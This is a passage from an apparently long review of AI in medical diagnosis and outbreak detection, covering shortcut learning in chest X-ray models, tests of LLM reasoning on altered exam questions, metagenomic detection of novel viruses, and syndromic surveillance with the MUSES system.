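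In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. X-rays taken with the drain in place can still carry the label "pneumothorax". A model trained on them can therefore learn a shortcut, which is to look for the drain rather than the pneumothorax itself.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, then labelled the test images to check. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Hospitals most need to find the untreated patients, those without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while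 a treated one is usually benign.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) confirmed the bias in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, using 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. They also tried to reduce it by outlining, in the training images, where the lung had come away from the chest wall. About half of the positive training images for their earlier algorithm had these outlines, and all of them did for the final one.

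| Pneumothorax on one side | Share of cases | AUROC, earlier algorithm | AUROC, final algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | 75% | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without drain | 25% | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| All | 100% | 0.726 | 0.877 |

When both subgroups share the same controls, the overall AUROC is the average of the two subgroup values, weighted by size. For the earlier algorithm, 0.75 × 0.767 + 0.25 × 0.601 gives about 0.73. An algorithm that is only slightly better than chance on untreated patients can therefore have a passable overall AUROC if most of the test patients have been treated.

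The hardest comparison was between patients with untreated pneumothoraces and control patients who had a drain for some other reason. The earlier algorithm could not separate these two groups at all. The final algorithm did better, but the outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because its training data also came from more clinics and included a few images from the test hospital.

A simpler remedy is to leave out every image with a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUROCs above 0.94 for two systems developed this way. Leaving out images works only for shortcuts someone has already noticed. Rueckel and colleagues argue that outlining the disease should also weaken unknown shortcuts. This seems plausible, but they tested it only on drains.

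### Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the hip-fracture subgroups in advance, which is thorough but can't reveal a subgroup that nobody thought of. Reviewing the model's errors revealed the drains, but this method depends on a person spotting the pattern, and a rare form may produce too few errors for a pattern to be visible.

They also tried an automatic method, which clusters the test images of a disease by their features and compares the clusters' error rates. It worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it barely separated images with metal implants from the rest.

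*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can miss a failing subgroup, because the detail that defines it may leave little trace in the features. As with new diseases, training encourages a network to ignore that detail. Hospital records don't necessarily help either, because the groups in which a model fails do not always match the information developers have about their patients (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

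### Why an OOD detector may not help

An atypical case of a disease can look like a typical case of something else. A small untreated pneumothorax may resemble a healthy lung, and a heart attack without chest pain may resemble a stomach complaint. Because these inputs resemble the training data, the classifier may assign high confidence to its answer, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score may not flag them.

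Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with nausea and tiredness. Of these, 980 have a stomach complaint and 20 are having a heart attack, and nothing in their recorded data separates the two groups. The most accurate classifier would label all 1,000 as stomach complaints, so it would be right 98% of the time but miss every heart attack. An OOD detector would be unlikely to flag the 20, because the training data contain many patients just like them.

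More training data would not fix this, because the missing information is not in the record. A doctor would get it by ordering an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) or a blood test, and a 2% chance of a heart attack is high enough to justify either test. A system could do the same if its developers set it to recommend tests based on how harmful it would be to miss a disease, instead of just naming the most likely disease.

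Some atypical cases look strange, such as a common rash in an unusual place, and a detector may well catch those. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that distance-based detectors struggle with subtle variations in how an image was taken, even when these variations make the classifier less accurate.

### Do language models reason, or match familiar patterns?

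A language model could in principle handle an unusual case by applying what it has learned about the disease, even if its training data included no similar patient. Ordinary exam questions are a poor test of this because the familiar answer is usually right. They are also too easy now. Vals AI, which evaluates models, has retired MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, because almost all recent models score above 95%.

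In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. With the original answer missing, a model that relies on familiar patterns should be more likely to pick a wrong option than one that works out the answer from the case.

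All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini dropped from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. Newer models have since superseded all six.

Poor medical reasoning may not explain the whole drop. A model might work through the case properly and then choose the best of the remaining options, as exams usually require. Doctors might do this too, but none took the altered questions.

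Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) repeated the substitution in *ReMedQA* on more than 3,000 questions from three exam collections. They compared the substituted version of each question with six others, including the original, one with relabelled options and one with no options.

| Model | Accuracy on the other six versions | Accuracy with "None of the provided options" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81–91% | 64% |
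| GPT-OSS-120B | 82–87% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82–89% | 55% |

The weakness clearly remained, although these models are smaller and the researchers ran them with low or medium reasoning effort. Some of the apparent errors may also be sound answers. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 altered questions after the clinician checked them, so a substitution across thousands of questions probably produces some where "none" is not clearly correct.

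In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on questions altered in four ways, one of which was a similar substitution. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 percentage points lower on the English questions and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. Those figures combine all four kinds of change, and some of the altered questions are harder for anyone because they require identifying every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

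The most recent evidence is *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested twelve current models on questions from four medical benchmarks, with and without the answer options. It concludes that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options rather than medical knowledge. Given only the options, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. Diagnosis in a clinic does not start from a short list of answers, so multiple-choice scores are likely to overstate how well a model would do there.

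### Cases built to mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a test of 100 questions written so that the familiar answer is wrong. The questions target the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a habitual solution when it no longer fits. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for an urgent scan. But the patient was born without a brain, so the right choice is to gather more information.

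Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 52% and o1 reached 48%. The models were also overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer when the researchers repeated a question. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports much better results for later models, with Claude 4.1 Opus scoring 75%. Neither it nor GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. Newer models have since replaced most or all of these too.

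With only five physicians, the human average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 75%, so the test can't show a small difference between physicians and models. The questions are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Still, models that once did clearly worse than physicians now do about as well. Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, and consistently wrong on 25%.

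Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result with *MedEinst*, a set of 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair contains an original case and an edited copy in which a few key findings point to a different disease and the rest is unchanged. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which the model gave the edited copy the same diagnosis.

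| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

Out of 100 pairs of original and edited cases, GPT-5 would diagnose about 54 of the originals correctly. On the edited copies of those 54, it would repeat the old diagnosis in 28, give the new correct one in 16 and name some other disease in 10. Repeating the old diagnosis, the error that makes atypical presentations dangerous, was common for blocked arteries in the lungs, which can resemble anxiety, and for early HIV infection, which can resemble flu.

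However, the cases are artificial, and Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable, which helps explain why even the original cases were so hard. Language models wrote and checked the edits, and all three checkers (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also tested. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%, which suggests the quality is good. No clinicians took the test, though, so doctors might have a high trap rate too.

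*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) argues that ten leading models were not just matching patterns. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the quality of a model's explanation closely tracked the quality of its diagnosis, as scored against an expert panel. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pattern matching and careful reasoning lead to the same diagnosis in a typical case, and a model can learn the usual explanation along with the usual answer. Cases like those in mARC-QA and MedEinst are more informative because the two approaches should give different answers.

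### Comparisons with clinicians on atypical patients

The most useful study would give AI and clinicians the same real patients, chosen because a known disease had presented unusually. The closest studies each lack part of this:

| Study | AI and clinicians compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shidara and colleagues | Several language models and five physicians | Real patients |
| *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* | Seven language models and 22 gastroenterologists, on 67 cases | Selection for atypical presentation; the cases were "challenging" for any reason |
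| Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* | A language model and physicians, including on real emergency cases | Selection for atypical presentation |
| *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* | A chest X-ray model and hospital residents | Residents' results on pneumothoraces without drains |

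None of the four studies directly tests a model on atypical patients, whether in imaging, electrocardiography or emergency care. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* uses atypical cases, but it evaluates only one chatbot and does not compare it with doctors.

The available results are mixed. In the gastroenterology study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now superseded, included a helpful diagnosis among its suggestions in 76.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% for specialists who used search engines and other reference sources. In the X-ray study, the model was worse than the residents at finding pneumothorax in a general set of images, and it performed poorly on cases without drains in a separate set. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports that language models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early and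 are weaker at listing alternatives. This is a problem for atypical patients, because the right diagnosis is often one of the less likely alternatives.

A proper comparison would have to be large. If 4.8% of heart-attack patients have no pain, as in the Brazilian registry, researchers would need about 4,200 heart-attack patients to find 200 without pain. They would also need to follow up patients who went home with another diagnosis. Otherwise the study would leave out the heart attacks that doctors missed, making the doctors look better than they are.

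## Can sequencing and AI reveal a pathogen nobody has seen before?

Hospitals usually test for respiratory infections with PCR, which copies a preselected stretch of a pathogen's genetic material until there is enough to detect. A PCR panel therefore resembles a closed-set classifier and can find only the pathogens on its list. *Metagenomic next-generation sequencing for the detection of viruses from respiratory samples* (Kumari, Sudheesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% to 40% of patients hospitalised with respiratory illness have no identified cause, even when doctors suspect a virus.

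Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for chosen pathogens, so even a virus that nobody has described leaves its sequence in the data. Software then has to recognise that sequence among millions of fragments, most of which come from the patient or from harmless microbes.

### From sample to report

*Laboratory validation of a clinical metagenomic next-generation sequencing assay* (Tan, Servellita and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that takes 14 to 24 hours. A technician extracts RNA from a swab or lung fluid and converts it into DNA. A sequencer then produces at least five million usable fragments, called reads, each about 100 to 150 letters long.

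The software first discards reads that match the human genome. It compares the rest with a database of known viral genomes to identify known viruses and new ones that differ only slightly. To find more distant viruses, it joins overlapping reads into longer sequences (assembly), translates these into protein sequences, and compares them with known viral proteins.

Assembly works only if there are enough viral reads. Suppose a virus has 30,000 letters, about the size of a coronavirus, and 100 of every million reads belong to it. Five million reads of 150 letters would then include 500 viral ones, with 75,000 letters in total, or 2.5 times the length of the genome. If the reads fall at random, the share of the genome that at least one of them covers is:

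share covered = 1 − e^(−c)

Here c is the total length of the viral reads divided by the length of the genome. With c = 2.5, the reads cover 92% of the genome. At 10 reads per million, c is 0.25 and the reads cover only 22%, so few of them overlap and there is little to assemble.

Translation helps because different DNA can code for the same protein. The sequences GCT GAA CTG and GCA GAG TTA share only five of their nine letters, yet both code for alanine, glutamic acid and leucine. Two viruses that separated long ago may therefore still have similar proteins even if their DNA looks unrelated.

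The UCSF software reports a virus if at least three separate reads or assembled sequences match it. A specialist then checks how the matches are spread across the genome and whether other samples in the same run contain the same virus, which could mean contamination.

These steps search and align sequences by fixed rules, without machine learning, and most virus discovery still works this way. In *Evolving strategies for virus discovery*, De Andrade, Silverj and colleagues (2026) surveyed 502 studies and found that tools based on similarity to known sequences accounted for most of the viruses identified. Machine learning is used mainly after assembly, to separate viral sequences from bacterial and other ones. The review lists 28 tools that rely on learned sequence patterns and 31 hybrids, which mostly combine such patterns with similarity searches.

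### How the UCSF assay compares with PCR

Tan and colleagues tested the assay on 191 leftover patient samples that the hospital had already examined with PCR panels:

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing positive | 103 | 5 |
| Sequencing negative | 7 | 76 |

Measured against PCR, the assay had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 93.8%. But PCR also makes mistakes, so the team investigated the disagreements by running further laboratory tests and reviewing the patients' records. This confirmed nine viruses that the PCR panels had missed, and most of the viruses that only PCR had found were absent on retesting. Measured against the corrected results, sequencing was right for 97.9% of samples and PCR for 95.0%.

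The corrected figures probably flatter both methods, because the team did not re-examine samples on which the two agreed. The two doctors who reviewed the records were also authors of the study, though they did so blinded. There is a small error in the paper as well. It gives the corrected agreement on positive samples as 98.7%, but its own count of 110.5 out of 113 comes to 97.8%. (The half arises from a sample with two viruses, one of them judged correct.)

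Untargeted sequencing detected one of the nine viruses, a rhinovirus (a common cause of colds), even though two PCR tests were negative. It found 12 reads spread across the virus's genome. The virus had mutated at places that published PCR tests rely on, which probably explains why PCR missed it. Tan and colleagues expect PCR panels to lose sensitivity for this reason as viruses evolve.

There is less evidence for severely ill patients, who might need the assay most. Only six of the virus-positive samples were lung fluid, which doctors tend to collect from these patients. In a separate test of 14 samples of thick, mucus-filled lung fluid, six failed quality control because human material swamped the viral reads. The assay found the virus in the other eight.

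Sequencing costs about $300 per sample in materials and labour, before analysis and other overheads, compared with $100 to $150 for a PCR panel. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest it as a second test for patients whose PCR result is negative, and for public health laboratories that receive unusual cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration granted the assay breakthrough device designation in August 2023, which can speed up review but is not approval. UCSF validated it for use in its own laboratory. Metagenomic sequencing was still not routine in August 2026, when Kumari and colleagues cited high costs and the lack of standard methods as reasons. The 66 studies they reviewed used many different combinations of sample preparation, amplification and software, which makes results hard to compare between hospitals.

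### Deleting known viruses from the database

To test whether the software could find a new virus, Tan and colleagues generated simulated reads from the genomes of 70 viruses that infect people and mixed them into data from a virus-free swab. They then removed each virus's close relatives from the reference database. For a human coronavirus, for example, they removed all human coronaviruses.

The software still identified all 70 viruses at 1,000 viral reads per million, as the paper's abstract reports. At 100 per million, it identified 69 of 70, which is the 98.6% sensitivity given in the paper's table of results.

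The amount of virus in a sample affects the chance of detecting a virus only distantly related to known ones. As a simplified example, suppose only 1% of a virus's reads come from regions that still resemble a known protein. If a sample of five million reads contains 100 viral reads per million, an average of five will be recognisable, and the chance of getting at least the three needed for a report is about 88%. At 1,000 viral reads per million, the average is 50, and a miss is very unlikely.

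Some of the matches were remote. After the researchers removed every virus in chikungunya's genus from the database, the software still detected chikungunya, which mosquitoes spread to people, but matched it to vanilla latent virus, which infects plants. Because the software cannot name a virus that is missing from its database, a specialist would have to realise that a plant virus in a patient's sample might be a sign of something new.

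The test was a simulation, so it is little evidence of how often the whole procedure would work on a real patient with a new virus. All 70 viruses also still had some relative in the database. Tan and colleagues write that if a virus barely resembled any known one, it would take much more work to establish whether it could even infect humans.

*PathoLive* provides a more realistic test, using data from the 2019 COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. Its program analyses reads while the sequencer is still running. The program's most relevant match was a SARS coronavirus, although its database did not contain the new virus. This case is easier than chikungunya with its genus left out, because scientists had already sequenced close relatives of SARS-CoV-2. It may also be more common, since viruses from the same family caused SARS, MERS and COVID-19.

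### Classifiers that judge a single read

If a read matches no known genome, a classifier can still look for patterns in its sequence. *PaPrBaG*, an early example for bacteria, always gives a prediction, even when similarity searches find nothing. Its developers saw this as a strength because it uses more of the data, but always giving a prediction is also the usual weakness of closed-set classifiers.

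*Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data* (Bartoszewicz, Seidel and Renard, 2021) extended a similar tool, DeePaC, to viruses. Its best model is a neural network that scans each 250-letter read with 512 filters that each respond to patterns 15 letters long. The network combines the responses into a score between 0 and 1 for whether the read comes from a virus that infects humans. The score for a whole genome is the average of its reads' scores.

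The researchers compared the network with BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar known sequences. The first test used viruses absent from the training data, although that data could include other viruses of the same species. The harder tests excluded entire species from training.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Human viruses recognised | Other viruses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
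| New viruses, pairs of reads | DeePaC | 89.9% | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| | BLAST | 80.6% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| New species, pairs of reads | DeePaC | 74.6% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| | BLAST | 47.1% | 17.8% | 76.4% |
| New species, whole genomes | DeePaC | 64.9% | 40.6% | 89.1% |
| | BLAST | 64.0% | 36.5% | 91.5% |

(Accuracy is the average of the last two columns.) DeePaC was much better on short reads from new species, but its advantage almost disappeared when both methods had whole genomes. BLAST's 47.1% is low partly because it found no match for about 36% of the read pairs, and the researchers counted each of these as an error. For someone looking for a new pathogen, "no match" is useful information and may be better than a guess.

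DeePaC's result depends heavily on which viruses it has to reject. Many of those in these tests infect bacteria or plants and are fairly easy to tell from human viruses. When Bartoszewicz and colleagues used only viruses of vertebrates and their close relatives, both methods did little better than chance on reads from new species. That comparison is much closer to the practical problem, because new human viruses often come from other animals.

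The researchers also tested SARS-CoV-2 with a model trained on data from July 2019. The virus scored 0.57, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the model correctly classified it as infecting humans. But its closest known relative, a bat virus, scored 0.55 and was also classified as infecting humans. A laboratory relying on these scores in 2019 would have had no reason to worry more about one virus than the other.

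*Whole-genome prediction of bacterial pathogenic capacity on novel bacteria* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues, 2026) presents PathogenFinder2, which predicts whether a bacterium can cause disease from all the proteins its genome codes for, rather than from single reads. On 4,286 genomes from species absent from its training data, it performed better overall than older tools. DeePaC's bacterial version detected more of the pathogens but wrongly flagged a large share of the harmless species.

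Ferrer Florensa and colleagues applied PathogenFinder2 to 2,739 bacterial genomes assembled from sewage, many from unknown groups. It classified 1,839 as harmless and 370 as possibly able to infect people. The researchers labelled the other 530 uncertain because their scores were close to the threshold. Nobody knows how many of the 370 can cause disease, so the trial does not show how accurate the predictions are.

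### Do larger genomic models help?

Genomic language models learn from DNA much as ordinary language models learn from text, for example by predicting the next letters of a sequence. Developers can then train a small classifier on the features the model has learned. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 such models on 58,314 viruses. They held out whole genera in one test and the most recently discovered viruses in another.

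The models had two tasks, classifying a virus at each level from kingdom to family and predicting its type of host, such as humans, plants or bacteria. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a class's members that a method finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The scores weight every class equally, however rare it is.

| Method | Group, unseen genera | Group, later discoveries | Host, unseen genera | Host, later discoveries |
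|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST | 47.7 | 41.2 | 92.5 | 65.6 |
| Kraken2 (matches short fragments) | 26.8 | 34.9 | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| LucaVirus (trained on many viruses) | 75.9 | 64.9 | 84.6 | 54.8 |
| Evo2-40B (very large) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 81.3 | 45.7 |
| Genos-10B (no viruses in training) | 18.1 | 10.7 | 56.5 | 5.5 |

LucaVirus was far better than the older programs at placing a virus in the right group, which would help a laboratory that had found an unfamiliar sequence. However, BLAST and Kraken2 beat every language model in the table at predicting the hosts of viruses discovered later, when all viruses were counted together. Among DNA viruses alone, several language models did better than either program.

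Ye and colleagues reported that the variety of viruses in a model's training data mattered more than size. Most models also did worse on viruses discovered later than on unseen genera, so a test that only holds out known groups may overstate how well a model would perform on a new virus.

Results for one held-out virus family support the same conclusion. *Ensemble Deep Learning Models on Raw DNA Sequences for Viral Genome Identification* reports a test in which the researchers removed all anelloviruses, a common and apparently harmless family, from the training data. Their system recognised anelloviruses as viral better than two older tools, but its AUROC was much lower than in other tests.

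Speed is another obstacle. *Fast and accurate taxonomic domain assignment of short metagenomic reads using BBERT* notes that many models are slow or perform poorly on reads of up to 300 letters, which make up most metagenomic data. It presents a model built for such reads, but the model sorts them only into very broad groups of organisms.

General AI agents may eventually choose and run these tools themselves. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) is a benchmark that gives agents raw or nearly raw sequencing data and a question, but does not specify a method. In one category, agents must flag unexpected organisms or unusual signals without being given a target, which is close to what a laboratory would have to do at the start of an outbreak.

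### Most unknown sequences are not new threats

Unmatched reads are too common in sewage to treat each one as suspicious. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025), in *METAGENE-1*, trained a language model on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic material from wastewater in the United States. When they ran Kraken2 on the data, 55% of reads matched bacteria, 2% matched viruses, 2% matched humans and other complex organisms, and 41% matched nothing.

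Suppose a new virus accounted for one in every 100 million reads, because few people were infected and their waste was mixed with everyone else's. A run of a billion reads would contain about 10 from the virus, among some 410 million that matched no known sequence. Almost all the unmatched reads would probably come from harmless organisms that nobody has sequenced.

Training a model on sewage sequences is a form of anomaly detection in which the normal data include unnamed organisms. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues report good results in a first test of this kind. It is harder to distinguish a dangerous new microbe from the harmless unfamiliar ones that also keep appearing. An unfamiliar sequence would be more informative if it became more common every week or appeared in several cities.

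### Can models rank the threats in advance?

Other models are meant to estimate which animal viruses could infect people before they do. In *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021) trained one on 861 virus species and obtained an AUROC of 0.773. The model rated 272 of 645 other animal viruses as high risk and another 41 as very high risk. Together these make up almost half of the candidates, which does not narrow the search much, though the 41 would be a manageable number to study.

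Their model also rated SARS-CoV-2 as a relatively high-risk coronavirus, even without training on SARS and its relatives. This is encouraging, but it covers only one event, and the researchers checked it after the pandemic had begun.

More data are available for bird flu. *Using AI to Assess Potential Zoonotic Threats* (Dominy, 2026) describes a model from Liam Brierley's team, which had access to nearly 19,000 virus sequences, 618 of them from people. Dominy reports that the model has a 91.9% chance of correctly identifying a virus at risk of spreading to humans. If it also raised no alert for 91.9% of the other viruses, only about 28% of its alerts in such a collection would be for viruses found in people. Some of the other alerts might still be real risks, because a virus that can infect people may not have done so yet. Brierley says the model can't predict spread to other mammals.

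Once a virus is circulating, models can flag variants that deserve attention. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues trained one such model, EVEscape, on sequences available before 2020 (*Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, 2023). It predicted the mutations later seen in SARS-CoV-2 about as accurately as large laboratory experiments did.

The vaccine company BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep built a warning system that ranks new variants as laboratories publish them. Beguir, Skwark and colleagues (2023), in *Early computational detection of potential high-risk SARS-CoV-2 variants*, report that it flagged all 16 variants that the World Health Organization (WHO) later singled out, on average more than six weeks before the WHO did. It selected less than 0.3% of new variants each week, but with 5,000 new variants a week, that could still mean up to 15 alerts, or several hundred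 a year. The lead time is measured from the WHO's formal decision, and scientists may have been worried about a variant well before that.

These variant models need large numbers of sequences from a virus that scientists have already identified, so they are evidence about tracking a known pathogen. Only the animal-virus models address what might emerge next.

In *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argue that trying to predict which virus will cause the next pandemic is a poor use of money. They say that too few animal viruses have caused pandemics to learn a reliable rule from them, and that a huge number of viruses are still undiscovered. They would rather monitor people in real time, so that health workers can find and sequence a new infection soon after it starts to spread.

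Supporters of risk models mostly reply that the models are for setting priorities, not forecasting pandemics. Wildlife surveys will keep finding new viruses, and laboratories can study only a few of them closely. Carlson, Farrell and colleagues expect models to help choose which ones (*The future of zoonotic risk prediction*, 2021). That is a reasonable defence of ranking, and an AUROC of 0.773 is better than picking at random. But the evidence so far favours Holmes and colleagues on forecasting. DeePaC's near-chance results on animal viruses suggest that a genome alone often reveals too little about an unfamiliar species.

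### Where should sequencing start?

If surveillance is the better investment, someone still has to decide which samples to sequence. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a study from the research organisation RAND, used a simulation to compare three approaches. All of them rely on metagenomic sequencing to identify the pathogen:

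| Strategy | What leads to sequencing |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Sampling runs continuously and increases when outside reports suggest an outbreak |
| Wearable | Devices detect changes in people's bodies |
| Syndromic | People show symptoms |

The simulated population resembled a deployed military force, and the simulated pathogen behaved like the original form of SARS-CoV-2. Environmental sampling improved detection the most, followed by wearables. Both lost much of their advantage over symptom monitoring when the disease spread very easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, or when people became infectious soon after infection.

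People who feel well do not go to a clinic, but they may still leave traces of a virus in the environment. If nearly everyone infected falls ill, symptom monitoring misses fewer of the early cases.

The ranking depends on assumptions about how well sequencing would work outside the laboratory, and Demarsh and colleagues consider these assumptions very uncertain. If software failed to detect a handful of new viral reads among millions of unknown ones, environmental sampling would lose some of its lead. They recommend a limited deployment to measure real costs and detection rates, and expect an actual programme to combine the three strategies.

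## Can surveillance systems notice an outbreak of an unknown disease?

Sequencing can identify a new virus only if somebody decides to sequence a sample that contains it. Syndromic surveillance can give them a reason to. In many places, hospitals send the health department a short note called the chief complaint for each emergency patient, such as "fever, vomiting since Tues". Software assigns each note to a predefined category, or syndrome, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and raises an alert when a category has more patients than expected.

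Surveillance systems can work well for familiar diseases. Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 studies in *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*. Of these, 42 found that a system worked on its own, and 16 found that it was a useful complement to others. An Italian system crossed its alert threshold for measles-like illness 54 days and again 11 days before the first officially notified case. But a study of a British telephone helpline found that, even if nine in ten patients had called during a local outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a bowel infection, the helpline data would have had only a 50% chance of revealing the outbreak before officials heard about it.

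### How fixed categories hide a new disease

Surveillance software has no category for a new disease. Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, point out that the software may group the cases with a more common illness or split them among several categories. Either way, the outbreak has to grow much larger before it stands out.

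Suppose a new infection causes a cough and sudden loss of smell, and 12 people with it visit a city's emergency departments in one day. If the city normally sees 400 respiratory patients a day, with a standard deviation of 20, the total rises to 412, only 0.6 standard deviations above average. If nurses record the cough for only half of the 12 patients, the total rises by just six. But if cough and loss of smell normally appear together in one patient a day, the chance of seeing 12 or more such patients in a day is about one in a billion.

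A health department could add a category for this combination, but only after someone noticed it. An older alternative compares each word's current frequency with its past frequency. This catches new words but misses new combinations of familiar ones, and it often flags typing errors and unusual abbreviations.

### Learning new categories from patients' notes

Nobles and colleagues developed MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan), which learns its categories from the notes themselves. It uses a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhoea".

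MUSES first learns 25 topics from past notes to represent the usual reasons for a visit. It then keeps those topics fixed and learns 25 more from the most recent notes, making the new topics as different from the old ones as possible. "Cough" alone would fit an old topic, but "cough" with "smell" could form a new one.

The system then looks for clusters of patients whose notes match a new topic. It counts them within groups defined by a period of one to three hours, one hospital or all of them, a range of ages, and sex. Each count gets a score for how far it exceeds the expected number. A common version of such a score, for C observed patients and B expected ones, is:

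score = C × log(C/B) + B − C, when C is greater than B

Twelve patients with cough and loss of smell would score 18.8 if only one was expected, while the 412 respiratory patients would score only 0.2 because 400 were expected.

With 53 hospitals, there are more than 12,000 groups to check even before dividing patients by age, so some will look unusual by chance. MUSES therefore uses randomised data to estimate how high the top score would be if there were no outbreak.

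New York City's health department evaluated MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 hospitals from 2010 to 2016. Its staff rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES and the 500 highest from a keyword system. The two lists were shuffled together so that the raters did not know which system had produced each cluster.

| | MUSES | Keyword system |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters in the top 500 | 320 (64%) | 246 (49%) |
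| Clusters to review to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
| Highly relevant clusters in the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

MUSES was clearly better, but a cluster could count as "meaningful" even if the department did not need to know about it. Of MUSES's top 200 clusters, 102 were real groups of similar cases that fit this description, including 28 for traffic accidents. Only 13% of the 200 were highly relevant to public health. The ratings also do not measure how many outbreaks both systems missed.

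Hurricane Sandy, which hit the city in October 2012, was a harder test. Over the following week, the clusters MUSES detected shifted from falls and breathlessness to depression and anxiety, and then to patients who needed dialysis or methadone because their clinics had closed. No existing category covered that last group. Epidemiologists had spotted it at the time by searching the records by hand, so MUSES found nothing that the experts had missed.

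Nobles and colleagues then let officials mark clusters as ones to monitor or ignore, and updated the model every two weeks. In a second blinded test, officials rated the top five clusters a day from this version and from a fixed one, using nine months of records from 2016:

| | With feedback | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant clusters | 49 | 32 |
| Different kinds of relevant event | 24 | 18 |
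| Clusters like those marked "ignore" | 3 | 78 |
| Clusters like those marked "monitor" | 18 | 8 |

Feedback almost eliminated the unwanted repeats. It also raised the number of relevant clusters from 32 to 49, but that gain matters less for finding new diseases, because 18 of the 49 came from topics that officials had already asked to monitor, such as carbon monoxide exposure. The other 31 came from newly learned topics, about as many as the fixed version found in total. Feedback did widen the range of events, adding rare ones such as a family's exposure to lead paint. Together, the two versions found 27 kinds of event, none of which was a new disease.

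The workload is also considerable. At five clusters a day, officials would have reviewed about 1,330 from each version over the test. Even with feedback, only about one in 27 of those was highly relevant.

Nobles and colleagues tested the fixed version of MUSES on a genuinely new disease, COVID-19, using New York records from March to June 2020. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to COVID-19. Most contained ordinary words such as "cough" and "fever" without naming the virus. MUSES can therefore detect familiar symptoms when enough patients have them.

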